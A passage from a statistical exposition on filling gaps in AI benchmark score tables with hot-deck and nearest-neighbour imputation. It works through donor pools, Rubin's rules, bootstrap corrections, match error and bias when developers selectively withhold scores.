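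Morris and colleagues tested pools of 1, 3, 5 and 10 donors on simulated datasets of 500 cases, with a quarter of one variable missing. When the regression was correct, the largest pool gave the best coverage and estimates at least as precise as any other, though it added a tiny bias when missingness depended strongly on the observed data. They "strongly caution against using a single donor" and recommend about ten. A single donor was then the default in SPSS and Stata. But when the regression had the wrong shape and the relationship was moderately strong, a single donor gave the least bias.

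Their recommendation of ten donors does not carry over directly to a score matrix. Ten donors are the nearest 3% of a pool of about 375, but they are half of the models tested in a column with 20 scores. Van Buuren gives 3, 5 and 10 as typical numbers of donors, and the lower end is safer for most benchmarks. Even three donors out of 20 may include a poor match, and Andridge and Little say the hot deck tends to break down in small samples for this reason.

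Another approach makes every model with a score eligible but gives more distant models a lower chance of selection. If the chance is inversely proportional to distance, Z receives A's score 38% of the time, B's 30%, C's 22%, D's 6% and E's 4%. Distant donors cause fewer bad fills than in an equal draw from all five, but they still cause some.

### Overused donors and duplicate models

In a column with 20 scores and 64 gaps, each donor's score fills about three gaps on average, and a typical mid-ranking model's score may fill many more. If that score is too high because test questions leaked into the model's training data, the error spreads to every recipient. Morris and colleagues add that reusing a donor heavily makes estimates less precise.

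Some survey statisticians use each donor only once. That is impossible when more than half of a column is missing, as it is for most benchmarks. A looser rule lowers a donor's chance of selection each time it is used. Andridge and Little note that the best limit on reuse is an open question, since a tight limit gives recipients worse matches. The analyst can easily count how often each donor is used and, if one model supplies a third of a column, rerun the fill without it.

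If Z lacks five scores, all five could come from one donor, or each could come from a separately chosen donor. Separate choices allow a better match for each benchmark, but they can produce combinations of scores that no real model would show. Andridge and Little give a survey example in which separate donors produce a former smoker who currently smokes two packs a day. A single donor keeps the scores consistent, but it must have scores on all five benchmarks. A compromise is to use one donor for each group of related benchmarks, such as all the coding tests.

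Variants of one model can make a pool look larger than it is. Suppose the table lists A at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with nearly identical scores on the first two tests and 30, 31 and 32 on the third. If all three versions were closer to Z than B is, the pool for $k=3$ would run from 30 to 32 instead of from 28 to 36, and repeated draws would look more precise than they should because one model was counted three times. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this by keeping one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks, which reduced their unfiltered table from 188 models and 316 benchmarks to 181 and 304. An analyst who wants to keep the variants can allow only one variant of each model into any pool.

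### No donor above the best model

Suppose that D, the strongest model in the example, lacked its score of 52 on the third test. Its three nearest donors would be A, B and C, at distances of 12.5, 13.0 and 16.1 points, so, like Z, it would draw from their scores of 31, 36 and 28. D beats Z by 10 and 15 points on the tests they share, yet both would get an average fill of 31.7, about 20 points below D's real score. E, the weakest model, would also draw from A, B and C, and its average fill would be about 20 points above its real score of 12. Hot-deck fills therefore pull the scores of the best and worst models toward the middle.

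A new best model always faces this difficulty, because every possible donor is weaker. *Missing data in ecology* notes that hot-deck fills cannot leave the range of the observed data, so a filled score can never exceed the highest score observed on that benchmark. Adding more models to the table does not help unless some of them are as strong as the recipient. Andridge and Little describe an extreme case in which every value is missing above some level of the matching variable. The hot deck then gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data, because no close donors exist. *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* states that the method makes no sense when the data are cut off in this way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their predictions were more accurate when the table contained a close peer, and they warn that their method is unreliable for a model without one.

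A maximum distance of 5 points would at least expose the problem by leaving D's cell empty. To fill it with a usable number, the analyst has to extrapolate. Local residual draws, the other method that Morris and colleagues study, take the recipient's predicted score and add a donor's residual, which is the donor's actual score minus its predicted score. A straight line fitted to the second and third scores of A, B, C and E predicts about 47 for D. Adding the residuals of A, B and C, about −3, +6 and −1, gives possible fills of 44, 53 and 46, much closer to the real 52. This works only if the line still holds beyond the strongest donor, and the table has no scores there to check it.

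### Nearest neighbours as matrix completion

Computer scientists developed a similar method called matrix completion, which estimates a table's missing entries from the known ones. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N²-Bench*, released a Python package called N² that collects many nearest-neighbour versions of it. The basic version measures the distance between two rows as the mean squared difference over their shared columns, then averages the target-column values of every row within a chosen radius. The package sets the radius by cross-validation. It hides some known entries, tries different radii and keeps the one that predicts the hidden entries best. An analyst could set the maximum distance for a hot deck in the same way. But averaging discards the spread in the donors' values, which multiple imputation needs.

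N² can also search by column, averaging the same model's scores on similar benchmarks, or in both directions at once. Its "doubly robust" version corrects for the difference between donor and recipient. It adds the donor's score on the target benchmark to the recipient's score on a similar benchmark, then subtracts the donor's score on that similar benchmark. With A as the donor for D and the second test as the similar benchmark, the estimate is $31+55-42=44$. Using B gives 53 and using C gives 46, for an average of 47.7 across the three donors. The residual method produced almost the same values because its fitted line has a slope close to one. The correction therefore helps at the frontier, provided that the gap between two models is similar on both benchmarks.

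Chin and colleagues tried the package on results for 15 open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 57 subject tests in MMLU. Each cell held results from 100 differently worded prompts, so they aimed to recover a whole distribution of scores. The methods therefore matched models on their distributions instead of their averages. Chin and colleagues kept each cell with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and estimated the rest. The error, measured as the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, fell as they kept more cells.

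The experiment shows that, under favourable conditions, similar models' scores are useful for estimating one another. All 57 columns came from one benchmark and were marked with the same software, and even the sparsest version of the table was fuller than the matrix of public scores, which was 23.3% full. Cells were hidden at random, so the donors were no stronger on average than the models whose scores they replaced.

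## Drawing several fills and combining them

Model Z scored 70 and 40 on its first two tests but was never run on the third, on which its three matched donors scored 31, 36 and 28. Once one of those scores fills the empty cell, Z's row looks like three real measurements. The analyst therefore fills the table $m$ separate times and compares the results.

### Rubin's rules

Suppose five draws give Z the scores 31, 36, 28, 31 and 36. Each test has 200 tasks, and the analyst wants Z's average over the three tests. A score of $p$% on 200 tasks has a sampling variance of $p(100-p)/200$, and the variance of a three-test average is one ninth of the sum of the three variances.

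| Filled table | Third test | Three-test average | Sampling variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 47.00 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 36 | 48.67 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 28 | 46.00 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 31 | 47.00 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 36 | 48.67 | 3.78 |

Rubin's rules turn these five results into one. Write $\hat Q_l$ for the estimate from filled table $l$ and $\hat U_l$ for its sampling variance. Then

$$\bar Q=\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^m \hat Q_l,\qquad U=\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^m \hat U_l,\qquad B=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l=1}^m(\hat Q_l-\bar Q)^2,\qquad T=U+\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)B$$

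The combined estimate is $\bar Q$. $U$ is the within-imputation variance, $B$ is the between-imputation variance and $T$ is the total. The extra $B/m$ is there because $\bar Q$ is an average over a limited number of random fills. The interval is $\bar Q \pm t_\nu\sqrt T$, where $t_\nu$ comes from a $t$-distribution with

$$\nu=(m-1)\left(1+\frac{U}{(1+1/m)B}\right)^2$$

degrees of freedom.

For Z, the average is 47.5, $U$ is 3.71 and $B$ is 1.37. The total variance $T$ is $3.71+1.2\times1.37=5.35$, so the standard error is 2.31. With 43 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.02, which gives a 95% interval from about 42.8 to 52.1. The missing score accounts for $(1+1/m)B/T$, or 31%, of the variance. Treating all three scores as measured would have given a standard error of 1.93.

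Rubin's formula for the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, assumes that a complete table would be large. Murray notes that Barnard and Rubin proposed an alternative in 1999 that works better in moderate samples, and suggested it for general use. The choice of formula makes a large difference for a benchmark's mean. In the earlier column with 20 real scores among 84 models, about 76% of the variance comes from the missing cells, again assuming that the gaps fall purely by chance. With 100 filled tables, Rubin's original formula gives about 170 degrees of freedom, while the alternative gives about 17. The second figure is more believable, since the 20 measured scores alone would support 19.

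### Why plain draws are improper

Murray lists three main conditions for proper imputation, which must hold on average over the possible patterns of gaps. $\bar Q$ must match the estimate from the complete table, $U$ must match that estimate's sampling variance, and $B$ must match the extra variance that the gaps cause in $\bar Q$. A random hot deck with a fixed pool fails the third condition even for a simple mean.

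Suppose 20 models without a score share a pool of 10 donors, the donors' scores have a sample variance of 16, and all 30 models are equally good matches for one another. The mean of the 20 missing scores can differ from the pool's mean because the donors are only a sample, which contributes a variance of $16/10$, and because the missing scores have their own scatter, which contributes $16/20$. The mean imputed score should therefore vary between filled tables with a variance of 2.40. Plain draws vary around the pool's mean with a variance of $16\times9/10=14.4$, so the mean of 20 independent draws has a variance of $14.4/20=0.72$, less than a third of the variance needed.

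Rubin and Nathaniel Schenker published a simple remedy in 1986, the approximate Bayesian bootstrap. For each filled table, the analyst takes two steps:

1. Draw ten scores with replacement from the ten donors. Some donors will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Fill the 20 empty cells by drawing with replacement from this resample.

The mean of the resample changes from table to table, with a variance of $14.4/10=1.44$. The second step adds $14.4\times0.9/20=0.65$, which brings the variance of the mean imputed score to 2.09, or 87% of the target. *Asymptotic Results for Multiple Imputation* (Schenker and Welsh, 1988) formally justifies the procedure for large samples. The remaining 13% is a small-sample shortfall, and Murray refers readers to a correction by Kim that changes the size of the resample. In this example, drawing eight scores instead of ten in the first step raises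 the variance to 2.43.

We can check these figures by estimating the benchmark's mean over a wider population of models. Fills make up 20 of the column's 30 cells, so $B$ for the column's mean is $(20/30)^2=\tfrac49$ of the variance of the mean imputed score. If that variance is 2.40, the total variance is $16/30+\tfrac49\times2.40=1.60$. This matches the variance of a mean of ten measured scores, $16/10$, which is correct because copying ten scores into 20 more cells adds no information. The approximate Bayesian bootstrap gives a total of about 1.46, and plain draws give about 0.85.

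All recipients in a filled table must share one resample. If each recipient had its own, the 20 draws would again be independent, each donor would have a one-in-ten chance on every draw, and the variance would fall back to 0.72. When recipients have different but overlapping pools, the analyst can resample the column's measured models once per table and then find each recipient's nearest donors in that resample.

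### One cell and a handful of donors

The approximate Bayesian bootstrap doesn't change the distribution of fills for a single cell with a fixed pool. Averaged over all resamples, each of the $k$ donors has a probability of $1/k$, so Z receives each of 31, 36 and 28 a third of the time, as it would with plain draws.

Let the estimand be the score Z would get on the third test. Assume that the donors are perfect matches, so that Z's unseen score and the $k$ donor scores are independent draws from one normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\bar y$ and $s^2$ be the donors' sample mean and variance. With unlimited draws, the fills have mean $\bar y$ and variance $\frac{k-1}{k}s^2$. The error, which is the difference between Z's score and $\bar y$, has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/k=\frac{k+1}{k}\sigma^2$, because both Z's score and the donors' mean vary. Since $s^2$ equals $\sigma^2$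 on average, the expected variance of the fills is only $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of the error variance they should match.

The nominal 95% interval is $\bar y\pm1.96\,s\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$. The real error divided by $s\sqrt{(k+1)/k}$ has a $t$-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, so the interval's true coverage is

$$\Pr\left(|t_{k-1}|<1.96\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k+1}}\right)$$

| Donors | Expected variance, as a share of what is needed | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
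|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 67% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% |

These conditions are favourable, with no match error and no hidden reason why the cell was not run. Part of the undercoverage comes from the missing variance. The rest comes from the multiplier of 1.96, which is correct only when the spread of scores is known, and three donors are too few to estimate that spread well. Correcting the variance alone would raise coverage with three donors to only 81%.

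A repair is to replace the copied score with the donors' mean plus a $t$-distributed residual:

$$y^*=\bar y+s\sqrt{1+\frac1k}\;t_{k-1}$$

The analyst draws a new value of $t_{k-1}$ for each filled table and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the fills as the interval. Under the same assumptions, this interval has 95% coverage for any $k$ of two or more. When several recipients share a pool, the analyst should instead draw a plausible mean and variance for the pool once per table, then draw each recipient's score from a distribution with that mean and variance, so that all the recipients share the same error in the pool's estimated mean and variance.

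For Z, the repaired interval runs from 11.6 to 51.7, three times as wide as the 25.2 to 38.1 from plain draws. Many readers will find it too wide to be useful, but three scores alone cannot justify a narrower one. Rubin's rules also cannot produce this interval, because a $t$-distribution with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so $B$ would not converge as the number of draws grows.

The analyst can do better by estimating the spread from the whole column. Each measured model also has nearest neighbours, and the differences between its score and theirs show how far apart matched models' scores usually are. If those differences implied the same spread as Z's three donors but with 15 degrees of freedom, the interval would shrink to 21.7–41.6. Pooling the differences assumes that the spread is similar for strong and weak models, which is more plausible after a logit transformation.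 The transformation also keeps the fills between 0 and 100. These fills are no longer strictly hot-deck imputations, because they are not actual donor scores.

### More fills remove only simulation noise

Another five filled tables would have given a slightly different answer, because $\bar Q$ varies between sets of draws with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{B/m}$. For Z's three-test average, that is about 0.5 points with five tables and 0.1 with 100. As the number of tables grows, the average approaches 47.2 and its interval approaches 42.9 to 51.6.

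Extra tables can make the interval for a single cell worse. With the five draws for the third test, Rubin's rules give an interval from 21.7 to 43.1. It is wide mainly because there are only four degrees of freedom, which makes the multiplier 2.78. As the analyst adds tables, the multiplier falls towards 1.96 and the interval shrinks to 25.2 to 38.1, the one that covers only 70% of the time. The extra draws add no information about Z. They only give a more exact picture of the distribution the analyst chose to draw from, so if that distribution is too narrow or centred in the wrong place, more draws will not correct the error.

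### Match error

Real donors are never perfect matches. The regression used to choose Z's donors predicted 34.5 for Z on the third test and an average of 33.3 for A, B and C. The pool may therefore be about 1.2 points too weak, which $B$ does not account for.

Adding models reduces match error only slowly when there are several matching variables. *Nearest neighbor imputation for general parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Yang and Kim, 2017) applies the result that, with $p$ matching variables, the distance to the nearest donor shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/p}$, where $n$ is the sample size, here the number of models. Having 16 times as many models cuts the distance to a sixteenth with one variable, but only to a half with four. The standard error of a mean shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. As $n$ grows, the bias from match error therefore becomes negligible relative to the standard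 error with one matching variable, but it may not with two, and with three or more it can eventually exceed the standard error.

Yang and Kim solve this by combining the matching variables into one number and matching on that. In a score matrix, the number could be a model's general ability or, as in predictive mean matching, its predicted score on the target benchmark. This works only if models close together on this number have similar expected scores on the target, which may not be true of general ability. A model that is strong at coding and weak at maths can have the same overall ability as one with the opposite profile, yet do much better on agent tasks. *Estimation for Nearest Neighbor Imputed Survey Data* also reports that the bias grows with the number of matching variables, and proposes an alternative estimator that was less biased and more efficient in simulation.

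Matching on one variable still leaves a little bias. Chen and Shao (2000), in *Nearest Neighbor Imputation for Survey Data*, derived it exactly for a matching variable with a long upper tail, where cases at the top have few close donors above them. By their formula, the estimated mean for a column with 20 scores and 64 gaps is too low by about 0.04 times the score difference associated with one standard deviation of the matching variable. If that difference is 15 points, the bias is about 0.6 points. The standard error in the same setting is at least 1.6 points, so this bias matters much less than the bias from matching on many variables.

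### Related models

The calculations so far treat models as independent, as Chen and Shao do with the people in a survey. AI models often share training data, methods and a developer, so they may score above or below expectation together.

Suppose that Z's three donors come from one developer, that their deviations from expectation have a correlation of 0.5, and that Z comes from a different developer. The correlation halves the expected sample variance of the donors' scores. It also doubles the variance of their mean, from $\sigma^2/3$ to $2\sigma^2/3$, because the shared error does not average out. Plain draws then have an expected variance of $\sigma^2/3$, a fifth of the $5\sigma^2/3$ the analyst needs. The shortfall would be much less severe if Z came from the same developer as the donors and shared the error to the same degree, because the shared part would cancel and the fills would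 have half the variance they need, as with independent donors.

To estimate the uncertainty in a benchmark's mean, the analyst can resample whole developers instead of single models, as survey statisticians resample clusters of households. The 84 models come from only 13 developers, so the estimate will be rough, but it will be more realistic than one that treats the models as independent.

Fills in the same row can also be dependent. If Z lacked two tests, and donors' scores on each had a variance of 16 and a correlation of 0.5, the sum of the two fills should have a variance of 48. Choosing a donor independently for each test gives 32, while taking both scores from one donor gives 48.

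### Variance estimators made for matching

An analyst who wants only a benchmark's mean can avoid multiple imputation by filling each gap once from its nearest neighbour and calculating the variance directly. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the models, repeats the matching and measures how much the recomputed mean varies, is not valid for this in general. Abadie and Imbens (2008) proved this in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*. They studied treatment effects, where the outcome of the most similar untreated person is used for each treated person, which is the same operation as filling a cell.

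The working-paper version of Abadie and Imbens (2006) calculates both the true variance and the average bootstrap variance for an example in which untreated people are the donors and treated people are the recipients. Let $\alpha$ be the number of recipients per donor. In large samples, the true variance is proportional to $1+1.5\alpha$, and the average bootstrap variance is proportional to about $1.74+1.24\alpha$. The bootstrap variance is 74% too large with very few recipients per donor, 19% too large with equal numbers, and 17% too small with very many recipients per donor. A column with 64 gaps and 20 scores has an $\alpha$ of 3.2, where the ratio of bootstrap to true variance is 0.98. The two variances nearly match there only because the lines cross near $\alpha = 2.8$ in this example, and they could cross elsewhere in another.

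In Abadie and Imbens's simulations, coverage was close to what the theory predicts. With 100 donors and 1,000 recipients, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered 93.4% or 91.5% of the time, depending on how the variance was centred. With 1,000 donors and 100 recipients, they covered 99.5% or 98.1% of the time. Abadie and Imbens concede that the errors are not huge, but stress that a larger sample does not remove them and that other data could make them worse.

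The cause is the number of gaps that each donor fills. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the donors and repeats others, so the remaining donors fill a different number of gaps than they did in the original table. *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* (2024) proves that the ordinary bootstrap works if the number of matches per recipient grows without limit as the sample grows. This helps little in a column with 20 scores, where a large pool has to include distant donors. Otsu and Rai (2015), in *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects*, developed a valid alternative that resamples residuals instead of people.

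Chen and Shao offer a formula that needs no resampling. Let $n$ be the number of models, $y_i$ the score of donor $i$, $d_i$ the number of gaps it fills, and $\hat\psi(x)$ the score that a fitted line predicts from the matching variable $x$. The estimated variance of the filled column's mean is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\,\text{measured}}(1+d_i)^2\big(y_i-\hat\psi(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\hat\psi(x_j)-\bar\psi\big)^2$$

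where $\bar\psi$ is the average prediction over all $n$ models. The second term is the variance from sampling the models. The first is the variance from the donors' individual luck, and the square makes heavy reuse expensive. If 20 donors shared 64 gaps evenly, their luck would average out as it does in a mean of 20 scores. If four of them filled eight gaps each and the other sixteen filled two each, it would average out only as well as in a mean of 15.

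Chen and Shao tested the formula on weekly wages from the Current Population Survey, matching on hours worked. They drew samples of 100 or 200 people, deleted wages in 15 patterns, and repeated each test 10,000 times. The mean after imputation was within 0.2% of the true mean. On average, the variance estimate ranged from 6.2% too low to 5.0% too high, even though the straight line they used was not the best fit. In the sparsest test, 32% of wages remained, not far from the 24% of cells with scores in a column that has 20 out of 84. But whether a wage was missing depended only on hours worked, which they knew for everyone.

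Yang and Kim also use fitted values and residuals, but their method allows a bootstrap and covers medians and other quantiles as well as means. They assign each model its predicted score, plus $(1+d_i)$ times its residual if it has a measured score. They then resample these values while holding fixed $d_i$, the number of times each donor is used. The theory assumes that the sample is a tiny fraction of the population. If the estimand is the mean of only the 84 models in the table, the measured scores contribute no sampling error, and both this method and Chen and Shao's formula overstate the uncertainty.

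None of these methods gives an interval for Z's missing score or its rank. Those intervals still require several filled tables, with enough variation in the draws.

### When imputer and analyst make different assumptions

One group may publish a set of filled tables for others to analyse. According to Murray, Xiao-Li Meng introduced the term congeniality in 1994 to describe when this works. The analysis is congenial to the imputation if a single Bayesian model could produce both the analyst's estimate and variance from complete data and the imputer's distribution for the missing values, which is rarely possible in practice. If the imputer's model is more flexible than the analyst's and the analyst's method uses the data efficiently, the usual intervals generally have at least their stated coverage, but this isn't guaranteed if the imputer's model is more restrictive.

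Suppose an imputer matches models on ability alone, and an analyst later asks whether open models, whose weights anyone can download, do worse on agent tasks than equally able closed ones. Suppose also that the true gap is 10 points, and that the table has 20 models of each kind, with real scores for half of each kind. The donor pools are then half open and half closed, so an open model's fill is on average 5 points too high and a closed model's is 5 points too low. The filled table shows a gap of 5 points instead of 10, and Rubin's rules will build the interval around that biased estimate.

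To avoid this, Murray advises imputers to include as many variables as possible, because leaving out a relevant one usually does more harm than adding an irrelevant one. That advice conflicts with the case for matching on one number, and it is hard to follow when most columns are small. The imputer can at least include the groups that analysts are most likely to compare, and publish the matching rule so that others can refill the table for a different question.

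The mismatch is milder for Z's three-test average, and it widens the interval. If the estimand is Z's long-run accuracy, $U$ includes the noise of a 200-task test for all three tests, although Z never took the third. The donors' scores already contain that noise, so the total counts it too often. Under perfect matching, this overcounting makes the total variance about 2.4 too large, while the small donor pool makes it about 1.2 too small. The interval from 42.8 to 52.1 is probably somewhat too wide for the average, although the same fills give far too narrow an interval for the third test alone.

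Murray reports a cautious formula by Xie and Meng for analysts who cannot tell which way a mismatch goes. It adds the within- and between-imputation standard errors before squaring, giving a total variance of $(\sqrt U+\sqrt B)^2+B/m$. For Z's average, this raises the standard error from 2.31 to 3.14. The formula guards against understating the variance, but it would not change the 5-point gap between open and closed models. Murray also quotes the statistician Jerome Reiter, in whose experience very low coverage comes more often from biased fills than from a faulty variance formula.

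## Are similar models valid donors when the unseen score affected the gap?

Every interval so far relies on the assumption that a recipient's unseen score comes from the same distribution as its donors' scores. This assumption can fail when the score affected whether the cell stayed empty. How badly it fails depends on which part of the score had that effect.

A simple model separates the parts. The score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

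$$y_{ib}=\mu_b+\lambda_b\theta_i+e_{ib}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's average, $\theta_i$ is the model's general capability in standard deviations from the average model, and $\lambda_b$ is the number of points each standard deviation of capability adds on that benchmark. The specific part, $e_{ib}$, is the rest of the score, which includes both real quirks of the model, such as training on similar tasks, and luck in the test run. If a model's capability predicts a score of 60 and it gets 54, its specific part is −6. A model's other scores help estimate its capability but, in this simple version, not $e_{ib}$.

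### Gaps that depend on recorded facts

If the decision to run a test depends only on facts in the table, such as each model's price, the scores are missing at random (MAR), and a donor matched on those facts is valid. The analyst only needs donors at every price. A strict limit of $1,000 per model would leave no donors for models priced above that.

### Gaps that depend on capability

Suppose evaluators know each model's true capability from private experience and run an expensive agent test only on models above some threshold. The analyst can match models only on public scores, which measure capability with error. The reliability of these scores, $\rho$, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in capability.

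Models with identical matching scores still differ in capability, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ if everything is normally distributed. Suppose the cut-off falls at their average. The half above it have scores on the agent test and the half below do not, so the difference in average capability between donors and recipients is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\approx1.60\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

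| Reliability | Gap in capability, in standard deviations | Gap in points, if one standard deviation is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 3 |

Matching on more benchmarks raises the reliability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. If every pair had that correlation and shared a single underlying ability, the average of three benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.89, and the average of 18 would have 0.98. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

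These figures are probably optimistic for models released close together. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models span many years of releases, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. The same three benchmarks would separate strong models from weak ones less reliably among this year's frontier models.

The gap also grows as the average capability of a group of matched models moves away from the cut-off. If the average is one conditional standard deviation below it, only 16% of the models have scores, and those are unusually capable for their public results. At a reliability of 0.9, the gap rises from 0.50 to 0.57. In practice, the gap is smaller because evaluators judge capability imperfectly and have other reasons for running a test.

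The error reverses sign when strong models skip a saturated test, but it is usually small in points because such a test barely separates strong models. If one standard deviation of capability corresponds to only two points on the test, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations lowers the fill by one point, say from 98 to 97. That hardly affects the benchmark's mean, but it can put a new model behind an older one in a ranking.

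### Gaps that depend on the specific part

Suppose each recipient is matched to a donor with exactly the same capability. The specific parts of their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, and developers publish a score only when its specific part is positive. The published half of the scores then averages $6\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 4.8 points, above what capability predicts, and the unpublished half averages 4.8 points below, so the fills are 9.6 points too high on average.

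Closer matching cannot reduce this error, because the donors already match perfectly on everything that can be inferred from the other scores. The intervals also become too narrow, because cutting off the lower half of the distribution reduces the donors' standard deviation from 6 points to 3.6. With unlimited donors, a nominal 95% interval is $4.8\pm1.96\times3.6$, which runs from 2.3 points below the capability prediction to 11.9 above it. The missing scores all lie below the prediction, and this interval covers only 30% of them. An interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the donors' scores would cover none of them, because every donor is above the prediction.

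More donors make coverage worse because each extra donor narrows the interval around the wrong centre. With three donors, the repaired interval based on the $t$-distribution would cover well over half of the missing scores because it is so wide.

Real developers are unlikely to follow such a strict rule, so the next table varies the rule while keeping the 6-point standard deviation and the unlimited, perfectly matched donors. In its second row, the developer has a private forecast with a correlation of 0.5 with the specific part, and publishes when the forecast is favourable.

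| When the developer publishes | Donors' average specific part | Missing scores' average specific part | Gap | Coverage for one missing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the specific part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| When a rough forecast is favourable | +2.4 | −2.4 | 4.8 | 86% |
| When the specific part is positive | +4.8 | −4.8 | 9.6 | 30% |
| Unless the score is over 6 points below prediction | +1.7 | −9.2 | 10.9 | 35% |

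In the last row, developers withhold only 16% of scores, so the donors are nearly right. But the few missing scores are very low, and their imputed values are less accurate than under the stricter rule.

The second row's result is a much bigger problem for a benchmark's mean than for a single cell, where it looks tolerable because an interval for one score is wide anyway. With 84 models, half of them with published scores, the filled column's mean would be 2.4 points too high, with an interval of only about ±1.2 points. That interval would contain the true mean about 2% of the time. If only scores with positive specific parts are published, the mean would be 4.8 points too high, with an interval of about ±0.8 points.

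These errors also change sign if developers withhold unexpectedly high scores, as they might for a test of dangerous chemical knowledge. The donors' scores would then be 4.8 points too low.

### How much room correlated benchmarks leave

One reason to trust matched donors is that little of a model's score seems to be specific to one benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers per model largely determine its scores across all benchmarks. When they hid known scores, a method with two underlying factors recovered them best. In the largest gap-free blocks of their matrix, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models. They also cite a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's correlations are nearly as high between categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79), although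 its methods note swaps the two figures.

Prediction also works for new models. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only data from before its release and five of its own scores to predict the rest of its scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. Many cells are also empty because of a price, a deadline or a withdrawal date, which have little to do with how far a model's score on one test would have been from its expected score.

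This is a good argument for most purposes, but the unexplained variation is still large enough to allow the damage in the worked case. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 10% of variance that two factors leave unexplained amounts to a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores implies a similar standard deviation, about 6.8 points if the errors are normally distributed.

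Both estimates also use only published scores. If developers leave out disappointing results, the published scores agree more closely than the full set would, just as the donors' spread fell from 6 points to 3.6. Epoch AI cautions that its correlations rest on relatively few observations, which are subject to selection bias.

The same limitation applies to tests of nearest-neighbour methods on realistic gaps. Chin and colleagues report that these methods were often competitive and more stable than the alternatives across four real datasets, including one of film ratings in which popular films and active users are heavily over-represented. But they measured error on the film data by hiding ratings that users had chosen to give. Those ratings provide little evidence about the films that people avoided because they expected to dislike them.

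Developers' motives make the problem worse, because they gain little by hiding a score that buyers could have roughly guessed from the model's other scores. They have more reason to withhold a score ten points below that level. Withholding is therefore most likely when correlated scores are the poorest guide to the missing one. Even a developer that only compares its score with a rival's selects on the part of the score that general capability doesn't explain, because among equally capable models, only that part determines which ones beat the rival.

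Selection also biases the fills for gaps that are unrelated to the missing score, because it affects the donors. Suppose a column has 20 scores and 64 gaps. Developers withheld 13 of the missing scores because the specific part was negative, and published 13 of the 20 available scores because it was positive. The other 51 gaps and 7 scores are unrelated to the specific part. Only a fifth of the gaps result from selection, but the 20 donors average $13\times4.8/20$, or 3.1 points, too high. That error carries into every fill, including those for the 51 unrelated gaps. The analyst therefore needs to know where the donor's score came from, in addition to having a reason code for the empty cell, and should prefer scores from evaluators who publish every result.

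### Why the table cannot settle the question

Suppose 84 models are matched on capability, and the 42 with published scores average 64.8, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Perhaps all 84 would average 64.8 and the models to test were chosen at random. Or perhaps all 84 would average 60, with a standard deviation of 6, and developers withheld every score below 60. Both explanations can produce the same 42 published scores, but the missing scores would average 64.8 in the first case and 55.2 in the second.

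Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Let $m$ be the pattern of filled and empty cells. Any model of the scores and the pattern together can be written as

$$f(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}},m)=f(m)\,f(y_{\text{obs}}\mid m)\,f(y_{\text{mis}}\mid y_{\text{obs}},m)$$

The analyst can use the data to estimate the first two factors on the right. The data provide no direct evidence about the last factor, which is the distribution of the missing scores given everything observed. This is because comparing the model with the data requires integrating over the missing scores, and the last factor integrates to one whatever its form.

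The proof starts from any fitted model in which scores are missing not at random (MNAR). It keeps the first two factors and replaces the last with $f(y_{\text{mis}}\mid y_{\text{obs}})$, the same model's prediction for the missing scores from the observed scores alone. The resulting MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well but usually predicts different scores for the empty cells.

The shape of the published scores can reveal selection only if we know what shape the complete set would have had. Scores that piled up just above 60 and stopped there would suggest a hidden lower half if we knew that the complete set would have formed a bell curve. Molenberghs and colleagues accept that statisticians can test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the test is valid only if that MNAR model is correct. The MNAR model's MAR counterpart, they add, usually does not belong to any standard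 family of distributions, so an analyst might find it less natural, but the data still cannot exclude it.

The observed table can show that the gaps are not completely random, for instance if models without an agent score do worse at coding. Matching on coding scores would adjust for that difference. Only new evidence, such as real scores from some of the empty cells, can show whether the missing agent scores still differ from those of the matched donors.

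### Students who answered the questions they had declined

Education researchers have collected such evidence. Some examinations let students choose which questions to answer, so a table of students against questions has gaps created by the students' choices. Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked 213 high school students who had taken the Advanced Placement Chemistry examination to choose among several multiple-choice questions, then required them to answer all of the questions, including those they had declined.

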